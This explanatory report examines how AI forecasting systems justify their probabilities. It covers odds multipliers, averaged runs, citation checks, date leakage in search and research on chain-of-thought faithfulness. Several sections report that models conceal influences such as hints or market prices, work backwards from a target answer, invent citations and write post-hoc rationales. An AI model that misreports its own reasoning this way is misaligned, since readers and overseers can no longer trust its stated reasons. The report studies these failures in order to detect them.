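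Most of the accuracy on the threshold questions came from the base probability. Alone, it scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved that to 0.094. Two specialised time-series models, given a year of past data, scored about 0.124. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) also found past frequencies hard to beat. Over 16 question sets, a simple program that relied mainly on how often each data series had risen averaged 0.184, against 0.205 for a program that used fixed rules to imitate a team of reasoning agents. Because of those fixed rules, the comparison doesn't show what a language model's reasoning would have added.

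To find out which parts of AuditForecast mattered, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. Every change made the score worse, as expected from the design. The full system scored 0.0764, compared with 0.0817 without the scope check and 0.0824 without the independence check. It scored 0.0815 when the agent weighed the same factors in prose and then chose a number, and 0.0807 when the agent added and subtracted percentage points.

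However, this test used only 37 events. FutureSearch's margin of error of 0.003 on 1,810 questions would grow to about 0.02 on 37. The versions of AuditForecast have a lot in common, so the true margin may be smaller, but a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

The independence check has somewhat better support because its effects are visible in the forecasts. It led the agent to merge factors on 43% of the events. On those events, the average number of factors fell from 2.62 to 1.12, and their combined effect on the forecast shrank by more than a third. GPT-5.6, acting as a judge, found double counting at a rate of 5.8% with the check and 12.7% without it. Claude Opus 4.8, also acting as a judge, found rates of 8.7% and 12.7%. The remaining double counting is unsurprising, since the same agent proposes the factors and decides whether they are independent.

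Requiring a list of numbers is not enough. Cao and colleagues also tried a looser format in which the agent listed its evidence, weighted each item and combined the weights by any method. It almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted the weights, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. The steps are visible, but nothing justified starting at 50%, so a reader cannot tell whether a mistake lies in the starting point or in the weights. With GPT-5.4, the looser format scored 0.124 on Polymarket and 0.160 on Kalshi, compared with 0.115 and 0.146 for AuditForecast on the same questions.

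Murphy's experiments give a reason to doubt the multipliers. He took the evidence that the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster had collected on 80 questions and updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule instead of relying on the agent's judgement. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it were not. The ratio of the two ratings served as the multiplier. The best version scored about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the agent's judgement and 0.136 for ignoring the evidence.

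That best version also needed a correction that cut the weight of all the evidence by about two thirds, which suggests that the ratings overstated the evidence or counted it more than once. Murphy chose the size of the correction using the same 80 questions, so the score of 0.117 may overstate the version's accuracy. When he asked the model for the ratio directly, the results were worse, with ratios that were too large and often pointed in the wrong direction.

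In AuditForecast, the model also states its multipliers directly, but under easier conditions. A stronger model sets them for one or two consolidated factors after finishing its research, whereas Murphy's procedure scored each batch of search results as it arrived. These differences may explain why the multipliers helped in AuditForecast and hurt in Murphy's study. Even so, when Cao and colleagues reviewed their own agent's work on resolved questions, they found that it overstated factors more often than it understated them.

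### What the arithmetic leaves hidden

Anyone can check that 0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 is 0.229. But the agent picked 0.78, without calculating it, because it seemed to match evidence the agent had described as moderately unfavourable. A factor of 0.7 or 0.9 would also have fitted that description.

An agent can still choose multipliers that produce a number it would have given anyway. Suppose the base probability for a bill is 30% and the agent has seen a market price of 45%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for the party leader's endorsement and by 1.27 for a favourable poll takes the forecast to 45%. Neither multiplier looks unreasonable, and the report need not mention the market. It would look more rigorous than an ordinary rationale but be no more faithful to how the agent reached its forecast.

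The multipliers had limited influence on the forecasts that Cao and colleagues examined most closely. For events where the independence check merged factors, the average adjustment would move a 30% forecast to about 33%. An agent aiming for a particular number would have more freedom in choosing the base probability, as another of the paper's examples shows.

The question was whether the Seattle Mariners would beat the St. Louis Cardinals in a baseball game. Seattle had won 42.3% of its games and St. Louis 58.3%. AuditForecast moved both records towards 50%, because the season was only a month old, and then put them into a standard formula for the chance that one team beats another. It reported a base probability of 47%. The formula gives 34% with the original records, and the report doesn't show how far the agent moved them.

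Reaching 47% requires moving them about four fifths of the way. That may well be sensible so early in a season, but the choice affects the forecast more than either of the multipliers that followed, 0.90 for Seattle's poor away record and 1.60 for its better starting pitcher. Together, the multipliers turn a base of 47% into the published forecast of 56% for Seattle, but they would have turned 34% into 43% and made St. Louis the favourite. An outsider can discover this because the formula and its inputs are published, which is a real advantage over prose. But a format that requires "method, inputs and assumptions" should also require every adjustment to the inputs, so that a reader can reproduce the base probability.

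Cao and colleagues did not test whether the agent fits its multipliers to a number. Their closest test measured consistency by running the system five times on each of 50 events. The forecasts for an event typically varied by about four percentage points. When the same factor appeared in several runs, GPT-5.4 moved the forecast in the same direction 86% of the time, and the size of the multiplier changed little. These results rule out multipliers chosen at random but not fitting, because an agent that fits its multipliers to the same number each time would also choose similar ones.

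A more direct test would change the base probability and check whether the multipliers change too. In the example of the bill, a researcher could tell the agent that the base is 50% instead of 30% and leave the evidence about the endorsement and the calendar unchanged. If the multipliers reflect that evidence, they should stay near 1.5 and 0.8, and the forecast should rise to 55%. If the agent chooses the multipliers to reach 34%, their product will fall from 1.2 to about 0.5. Forcing the agent to answer before it reasons could show whether it already had a number to aim for.

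An operator can also make fitting harder by dividing the work. A model could set each multiplier after seeing only the question and one piece of evidence, without the base probability, the market price or the other factors. Ordinary code would then do the multiplication. A model working this way cannot detect overlap between factors, so a separate check for independence would have to come first.

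### Rationales for averaged forecasts

All of this applies to one run of one agent. When operators publish an average of several runs, as many do, no single run's calculation leads to the published number.

One forecast by Murphy's agent shows how awkward this can be. He ran the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster five times on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change. The five forecasts averaged 57%. In one run, the forecast first fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% when the agent learned of the presidential order and found that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% through seven more steps. Just before submitting, the agent concluded that WorldAtlas used fixed map images that somebody would have to edit by hand, which could take years, and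 it lowered the forecast to 28%.

WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. The other four runs missed the point about the images, and their forecasts averaged about 64%. An operator who published 57% with a rationale from one of those four would have left out the best argument in the set. The remaining run's rationale includes that argument but supports 28%. A new explanation written to fit 57% would give reasons that could not have influenced the number.

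Dropping the average would solve the problem but make the forecasts somewhat less accurate. On WorldAtlas, the average did worse than the best run, but nobody knew beforehand which run that would be. Murphy found that accuracy across 400 questions improved as he averaged more runs, and Liptay and colleagues saw a similar gain from averaging their four agents. FutureSearch advises developers to try running an agent twice before they work on improving it. However, *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*, a spring 2026 survey of people who build forecasting bots, found that bots that averaged several forecasts did not score significantly better in tournaments. The bots also differed in many other ways, so the survey is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

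Another approach is to have a model read the reasoning from every run, settle the disagreements and produce one final forecast with one rationale. On the WorldAtlas question, such a model might have recognised that the map images mattered. Murphy tried this approach in preliminary work, giving the final model all the traces but not their probabilities, and it did worse than simply averaging the runs' probabilities. He gives no figures, and a stronger model or different instructions might do better. An operator who wants a single rationale should check whether producing it this way makes the forecasts less accurate.

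The simplest honest solution is to publish the disagreement between runs. For WorldAtlas, the text might read: "Our forecast of 57% is the average of five runs. Four put more weight on the presidential order and on Google's decision to follow it. One gave 28%, because WorldAtlas appears to use fixed images that somebody must edit by hand." Readers can then see where the number came from and which fact to investigate.

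In a calculation like AuditForecast's, the operator could average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, so that each factor keeps a definite share of the result. Suppose two runs start from a base of 30%. One finds a factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 and forecasts 39%, and the other finds a different factor that multiplies them by 0.8 and forecasts 26%. The average in log odds is 32%, which is exactly the result of multiplying the base odds by the square roots of the two multipliers, 1.22 and 0.89. The operator can therefore publish one list of factors, with the weight each had in the final number. Averaging this way need not reduce accuracy, since Murphy found it slightly better than averaging the probabilities.

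An operator who corrects a forecast for past errors should include the number before and after the correction in the rationale and explain the change in a sentence. Operators should also check that the correction improves their forecasts. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating his agent when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that case, leaving the number uncorrected keeps it closer to the reasons given for it, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

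## Checking the cited sources

A forecast can follow logically from its rationale even when the rationale relies on a source that is missing or misread. Checking a cited source means asking whether it exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether it was available when the system made the forecast, and whether it influenced the forecast. A reader can usually answer the first two questions with a browser, but the third depends on which dates the publisher kept. Answering the fourth usually requires an experiment that removes or plants a source.

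### Does the source exist?

A reader can check a cited source by opening its link and, if nothing loads, looking for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) automated this check in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, using the links that ten search models and research agents cited when answering a set of 100 queries. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed to load. The researchers classed a link as invented if it both failed to load and had no archived copy, which was the case for 3% to 13% of the links.

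The worst results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep-research mode, in which an agent searches at length and writes a long report. It gave 113 links per query and apparently invented 13% of them. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, and about two thirds of its dead links had once been real pages. These systems are now old. Some of the "invented" pages may also be real ones that the archive never saved.

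Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues report that when they gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because sites blocked automated visits or charged for access. More simply, a forecasting operator can delete any citation to a page that doesn't appear in the agent's search log.

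### Does it support the sentence?

A link can work even when the sentence citing it is wrong. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's research agent cited a real paper but credited it to Kulkarni, who was not one of its authors. To catch such mistakes, someone has to find the relevant passage in the source and compare its names, figures, dates and conditions with those in the sentence.

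*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make this comparison for reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 research queries. Software paired each link with the claims it appeared to support, fetched the page and passed the claims and page to the judge model. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both ran forecasting agents in the tests by Liptay and colleagues, reached 54% and 48%.

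These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The judge marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, including any that were the model's own commentary.

Citations became less reliable as the agents did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. At a limit of 10, near the low end of what a typical forecasting agent uses, the rates were 74% and 46%. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but agents that read more may also write longer reports with more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong. Either way, a long source list doesn't show that a forecast was made carefully.

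*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found fewer errors in answers to biomedical questions, partly because its judge model could also rate a claim as partially supported. Of about 4,600 citations to real papers, 15.9% did not support the claim at all. With a second judge model, the rate was 10.6%. Both judges were given only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. Since two judges can differ by this much, an operator who automates the check should have people review a sample.

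Errors can also enter before the model writes the rationale. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a research system in which some agents write one-page notes on their research and another agent writes the report from those notes. A sentence in the report can match the notes and still misstate the source because the notes do. Forecasting pipelines that pass on summaries instead of articles, as Halawi and colleagues' pipeline did, carry the same risk, so the checker has to read the original source.

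### What the Nigerian forecast left out

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead. The rationale for the 72% strike forecast quoted the "no going back" line from the union's president, Chris Piwuna, but left out his statement at the same press conference that "we will meet after the expiration to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike. The agent's notes also recorded that tougher action would follow if the government failed to meet the union's demands. The rationale left out this condition too, and presented an indefinite strike as the next step in an explicit plan.

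Liptay and colleagues read the omitted sentence as the union reserving its decision. The sentence is a weaker hedge than that, because Piwuna spoke of deciding when to begin, not whether. But timing also mattered, because when the union suspended the warning strike on 22 October, it gave the government a month, nearly half the time left before the question closed.

The missing hedge probably doesn't explain the whole error. The rationale did cover progress on five of the union's seven demands. It also contained an unsourced claim that most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones. All ten of the agent's searches concerned the 2025 dispute rather than earlier strikes. FutureSearch's own system, which forecast 30%, used a different part of the union's history, that it typically gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. Someone who checked only the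 cited pages would have missed the claim about past strikes.

A checker should test the important claims that have a source and list those that don't. The checker should also read the paragraphs around each quotation in the source, looking for conditions introduced by words such as "if" and "unless". An operator who has kept the trace can also have a second model list any evidence that appears in the agent's notes but not in the rationale.

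The agent opened seven news pages, but they contained fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. Judging by the headlines, three covered the start of the warning strike and two covered the same progress in the talks. Several links to one original report count as one source. Extra coverage makes it more certain that Piwuna made the threat, but not that the union would carry it out. Counting his threat once for each article would be double counting, which AuditForecast's independence check is meant to prevent. Publishers can help by grouping links under the statement, document or dataset they come from.

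### Was it available at the time?

Suppose an agent cites an online profile of a government minister in March. The minister resigns in May, and an editor adds this to the profile. A reader who follows the link in June will find the outcome there, so the forecast will look either prescient or rigged. If the agent made the forecast in March, that impression is wrong, because the page did not yet mention the resignation. If the agent was pastcasting, it may have read the edited page and learned the answer.

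Researchers who use pastcasting often limit searches to pages dated before the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is unreliable. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, sidebars show current news beside old articles, and search engines often have the wrong date for a page. The paper gives the example of a search for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, limited to results from January–September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize.

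A search engine's ranking can leak information even when every page is old, because today's engine ranks old pages using data gathered since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. An agent pastcasting the pandemic from these results would get a hint that forecasters didn't have in 2018, and its source list would make it look prescient. The researchers cannot prove that later events changed the ranking, since they have no 2018 results for comparison.

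*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search engines' date filters fail. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, the researchers used Google's filter to collect about 100 pages that supposedly predated the question. For 41% of the questions, a judge model found at least one page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

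El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. The model scored 0.242 when it received only pages without later information and 0.108 when it received the pages with the most serious leaks (lower is better). This shows that a model will use leaked answers when it finds them. It doesn't show how much leakage improves scores on a typical benchmark, because they chose questions with known leaks and used the same model as judge and forecaster.

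Deleting the leaky pages doesn't fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page may have contained misleading evidence before somebody updated it, so deleting it spares the system a mistake it might have made at the time. An archive saved before the outcome is safer, but the ranking can still leak information about the outcome if a live search engine orders the archived pages, as happened with an earlier FutureSearch archive.

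A reader can judge what was available only if the publisher records several dates:

| What to record | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| When the question opened and when it closes | Which events count |
| When the system made the forecast, and the latest date of evidence it could use | Whether a source is too recent |
| Each page's stated publication and update dates | How old the information claims to be |
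| When the agent retrieved each page, with a saved copy | What the page contained at that moment |
| The model's version and release date | Whether it could have learned the outcome in training |

The model's release date is safer to use than the developer's announced training cutoff, because models sometimes have information about events after that cutoff. The Nigerian forecast shows why the other dates matter. The question's window opened on 15 October, but the agent, which ran months later on archived pages, used reports from as late as 21 October. A reader who knew only the opening date might mistake the later reports for leakage. The union suspended its strike on 22 October, so one more day of evidence could have changed the forecast considerably.

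### Did it influence the forecast?

A source can pass the first three checks without having affected what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between correct and faithful citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means giving a model retrieved documents to use in its answer. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it.

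Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that names Berlin. The model may answer from what it learned in training, then cite the document because the document matches its answer. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, since the model would have answered "Berlin" without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A faithful citation would look identical, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by comparing the document with the answer.

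To look for post-rationalisation, researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took short phrases for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to a different document without any supporting facts. Then they asked the question again. When the same phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words.

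The 57% comes from one 2024 model answering factual questions, using documents that the researchers had altered to elicit unfaithful citations, so it does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in general. The test also assumes that adding a phrase did not change how the model reached its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they did not verify.

In a forecast, a citation can correctly identify the source of a sentence even if that source had no effect on the probability. In the mayor example, the sentence about the council may well have come from the article about the council, yet deleting the article left the forecast at 12%. A publisher who claims that a source influenced the forecast needs evidence that it affected the probability as well as the sentence.

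The trace can sometimes rule out a source as an influence. If the agent settled on 12% before it opened the article, the article did not produce that number. If the system wrote the rationale first and searched for supporting pages afterwards, those pages did not influence the rationale. But reading a page earlier doesn't prove that the page affected the forecast or the rationale.

### Market prices and other people's forecasts

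The rationale in the mayor example left out its most important source, the betting price. Prices deserve particular attention because a forecaster can get most of its accuracy from them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which the best language-model system had access to market prices and scored 0.109 on a set of market questions. The prices alone scored better, at 0.096, so the system would have done better by repeating the price in its prompt. With access to the prices, the AIA system scored 0.075 on those questions, which suggests that a system can use a price and still improve on it.

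*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) tested models on 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi, giving them prices, news, both or neither. On average, the models did only slightly worse with prices alone than with both. With both, most of their forecasts were close to the price, though usually a little more cautious. A rationale full of news citations may therefore accompany a forecast based mostly on the market price, although closeness doesn't prove copying, because a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market.

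Readers who don't know that an AI system started from a market price can count the same opinion twice. An analyst who sees 35% on the market and 34% from the system may take the second figure as confirmation of the first, even though it adds little evidence.

Some operators block prediction-market websites. AIA Forecaster, for example, blocked the largest ones. The agent may still see betting odds, because news articles often quote them. An operator who claims that a forecast is independent should search the saved pages for odds and for forecasts by analysts, polling models, Metaculus users and other AI systems. Any that the agent saw belong in the source list, even if the rationale doesn't mention them.

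A price also needs an exact time. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with traders on the prediction market Manifold. The final price would have given the traders an unfair advantage because it reflected news right up to the outcome, so the study used the last price before each model's training cutoff where one was available.

The most informative disclosure is a pair of forecasts, one made before the system receives the market price and one made after. The source list might read: "Market price 35% at 09:00 UTC on 7 October. Our forecast was 28% without it and 33% with it." The publisher can then compare the Brier scores of the price and both forecasts over many questions. If the second forecast does no better than the price, readers can use the price instead.

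## Why stated reasoning can misreport its own process

A rationale can leave out the market price that determined a forecast even if nobody trained the model to hide it. People also leave out what determined their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. They were probably sincere but didn't know what had caused their choice.

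A language model can misreport its reasons because the reasoning it writes is only one of the things that affect its answer. For example, reading a price of 12% on a betting page can make the model more likely to answer "12%", whatever reasoning it writes before answering.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model writes its step-by-step reasoning, usually called a "chain of thought", before its answer, but it might have given the same answer without that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having a model write reasoning for questions from eight multiple-choice tests, then deleting the later sentences and asking for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science tests and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

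The researchers also inserted mistakes. In one algebra problem, they changed 24% to 20%, and the model carried the mistake through to a different answer. Inserting mistakes had the most effect on the same tests where deleting sentences had the most effect.

Reasoning could change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on the reasoning more in this test than in any other except algebra. So reasoning may still have influenced GPT-4's forecasts in the study by Halawi and colleagues, even though it did not make them more accurate.

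Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast between tasks in two newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer from many points in its reasoning. The first made the model answer immediately. The second used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The third asked another language model to infer the answer from the text so far.

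On exam questions that mostly tested recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the outside reader could. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning still read as if the answer were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the outside reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap doesn't always close on difficult questions.

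Backtracking and changes of position appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, though not reliably at the same moment. A false start like the one in the Nigerian trace may therefore reveal more about the model's uncertainty than an orderly list of reasons does.

Forecasts can also be settled before the model reasons. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that one forecasting model gave its usual answer on 67% of questions when made to answer before reasoning.

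A model's stated reasons can still be accurate if it settled on its answer before writing them. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then correctly list the rash and fever that led to the diagnosis. But a reader cannot tell that list from one written only to justify a guess.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter, and that the bias reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers. Even *the case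 for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this rules out the simplest account, in which a question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to exam questions for two models trained to reason at length, then looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

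A model can also build an argument to fit a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a note suggesting that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because it led to 4. A forecasting agent that chose its odds multipliers to reach a market price would be doing the same.

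Young extended the hint test to 12 open-weight models, whose full traces outsiders can read. None is among today's strongest models, whose developers often return only summaries of the reasoning, which makes the test hard to run on them. He asked each model 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. With the five hints that consisted of added text, models switched to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified 69.7% of these responses as acknowledging the hint. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

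Forecasting agents regularly see expert opinions and may see their own earlier forecasts, and models acknowledged hints of these kinds least often. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and 35.5% of hints that the model had given that answer before, compared with 79.4% of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its rate in Chen's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed.

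The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the judging method. A second method counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain keywords, and sent only the remaining cases to judge models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of that difference probably comes from traces that mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer. A forecasting model's rationale can similarly list the market price as one factor among several when the price determined the forecast. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have no ground truth for a model's underlying reasoning, so every such measure is a proxy.

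A model may be especially likely to leave helpful information out of its stated reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Market prices are usually helpful, so if this pattern extends to forecasting, a model may often use one without acknowledging it.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 7,400 pairs of questions, such as whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both must be wrong about one. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at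 least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type.

In the paper's March 2025 version, the rate among leading models ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning allowance to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a much larger allowance, the same Claude model's rate rose to 7.4%. It wrote more and invented reasons for "yes" or "no" on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. Models often altered the facts to suit the answer, giving one film release dates that varied from 1987 to 2013.

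Another possible explanation is that the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and those facts then produce the answer. The reasoning would then be wrong but still faithful to how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this cannot explain the whole pattern, because the errors were systematic and probes could partly detect the model's lean toward an answer before any reasoning began. They acknowledge that they have not settled whether the facts or the answer came first.

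Models also correct mistakes without showing the correction in their written reasoning. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-4o wrote an equation that set a number of bananas equal to twice itself. It later used the correct figure, 140, without explanation. The written steps do not lead to 140, so the trace omits part of the calculation.

### Rationales written afterwards

Many readers see only the final rationale, which can omit influences that the trace mentions. Young found words related to the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, which leaves less room to mention the hint.

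A model's explanation of an earlier answer may describe a standard method instead of the one the model used. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it relied partly on a kind of lookup table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When they asked how it had found the answer, it instead described the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

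An operator can create the same problem by having one model make the forecast and another explain it. Suppose the first model forecasts a 12% chance that the mayor will resign, and the second receives that number with five articles and instructions to write a rationale. The second model will probably find support for 12% in the articles, as it would have for 20%. Its rationale cannot disclose that the forecast was based on the betting price, because the second model never received that information. WorldMonitor's scenario texts carry this risk because the model that writes them receives the probability in its prompt. Giving the second model the full trace helps, but its rationale can disclose only the influences that the trace records.

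### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Critics argue that these experiments set too strict a standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful reasoning, because that assumes a network's internal computation can be described as a neat series of steps. On this view, any readable account has to leave things out, and an omission matters only if the reader needs the missing information.

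The best evidence that incomplete traces are useful comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that the hints in an earlier experiment were very easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the trace. METR wrote 131 hints, including some that were much harder to use, such as one that required the model to solve a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and then add 4.

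METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B by pairing the clues with maths problems that the model had failed on all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

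This result uses a relaxed standard of faithfulness. In one METR example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model says it saw the numbers in a dream, then works through the sum. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the steps are visible. Under a stricter standard that required the models to acknowledge the clue, they were unreliable even when the clues were difficult. Readers of a forecast need something closer to the stricter standard, because they want to know where a number came from as well as how the model did the arithmetic.

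A careful reader can still learn a lot from a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the source the model used. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and traces, but not the clues, and asked it whether the model that wrote each trace had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues so easy that the models needed no written reasoning to use them. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rates might differ in ordinary use.

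Misreported reasoning may also be harder to detect in forecasting. Solving a difficult maths problem takes visible work, so a correct answer without that work looks suspicious. A forecast of 12% doesn't require any particular steps, so a few sensible paragraphs about the mayor would look much the same whether or not the model had copied the price.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why a model's written reasoning is more informative on difficult tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A long enough chain of dependent steps cannot fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning, but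 only because it tends to, and that tendency could disappear. Even on hard tasks, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, and people might not understand all of that part.

### Whether forecasting needs written reasoning

Some parts of forecasting require written reasoning. To find out whether a union has suspended its strike, an agent must write a search query, read the results and choose what to look up next. A long calculation, such as the base probability in the Apple forecast, also requires written steps or code. Copying a betting price requires neither, so it resembles METR's easiest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge.

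The final judgement, such as turning ten articles into 35% instead of 45%, is harder to classify. It may take several steps, or it may be more like recognising a face. Reasoning did not help GPT-4 and added only about two percentage points of accuracy in the model that Sarfati and colleagues tested, though Murphy's running record of the evidence did help Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results suggest that once models have the evidence, they can often reach much the same forecast without writing out their reasoning.

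*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes that readers can check a mathematical argument for logical errors, but forecasts have no single correct line of reasoning to check against. The study told models to ignore what they knew about events after a certain date, then compared their forecasts with forecasts made in genuine ignorance of those events. Models trained to reason at length had the cleanest reasoning traces but the largest gap between the two sets of forecasts. Knowledge of later events apparently affected their forecasts without appearing in their stated reasoning.

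A forecasting trace is therefore better evidence of what the agent searched for and calculated than of why it settled on a particular number.

### Rewarding rationales that please readers

Training that rewards text for looking good can make stated reasoning less faithful. Developers often train models on people's ratings, or on scores from a reward model that predicts those ratings. Both the ratings and the scores are based only on the text, so they can't measure whether an explanation matches the process behind the answer.

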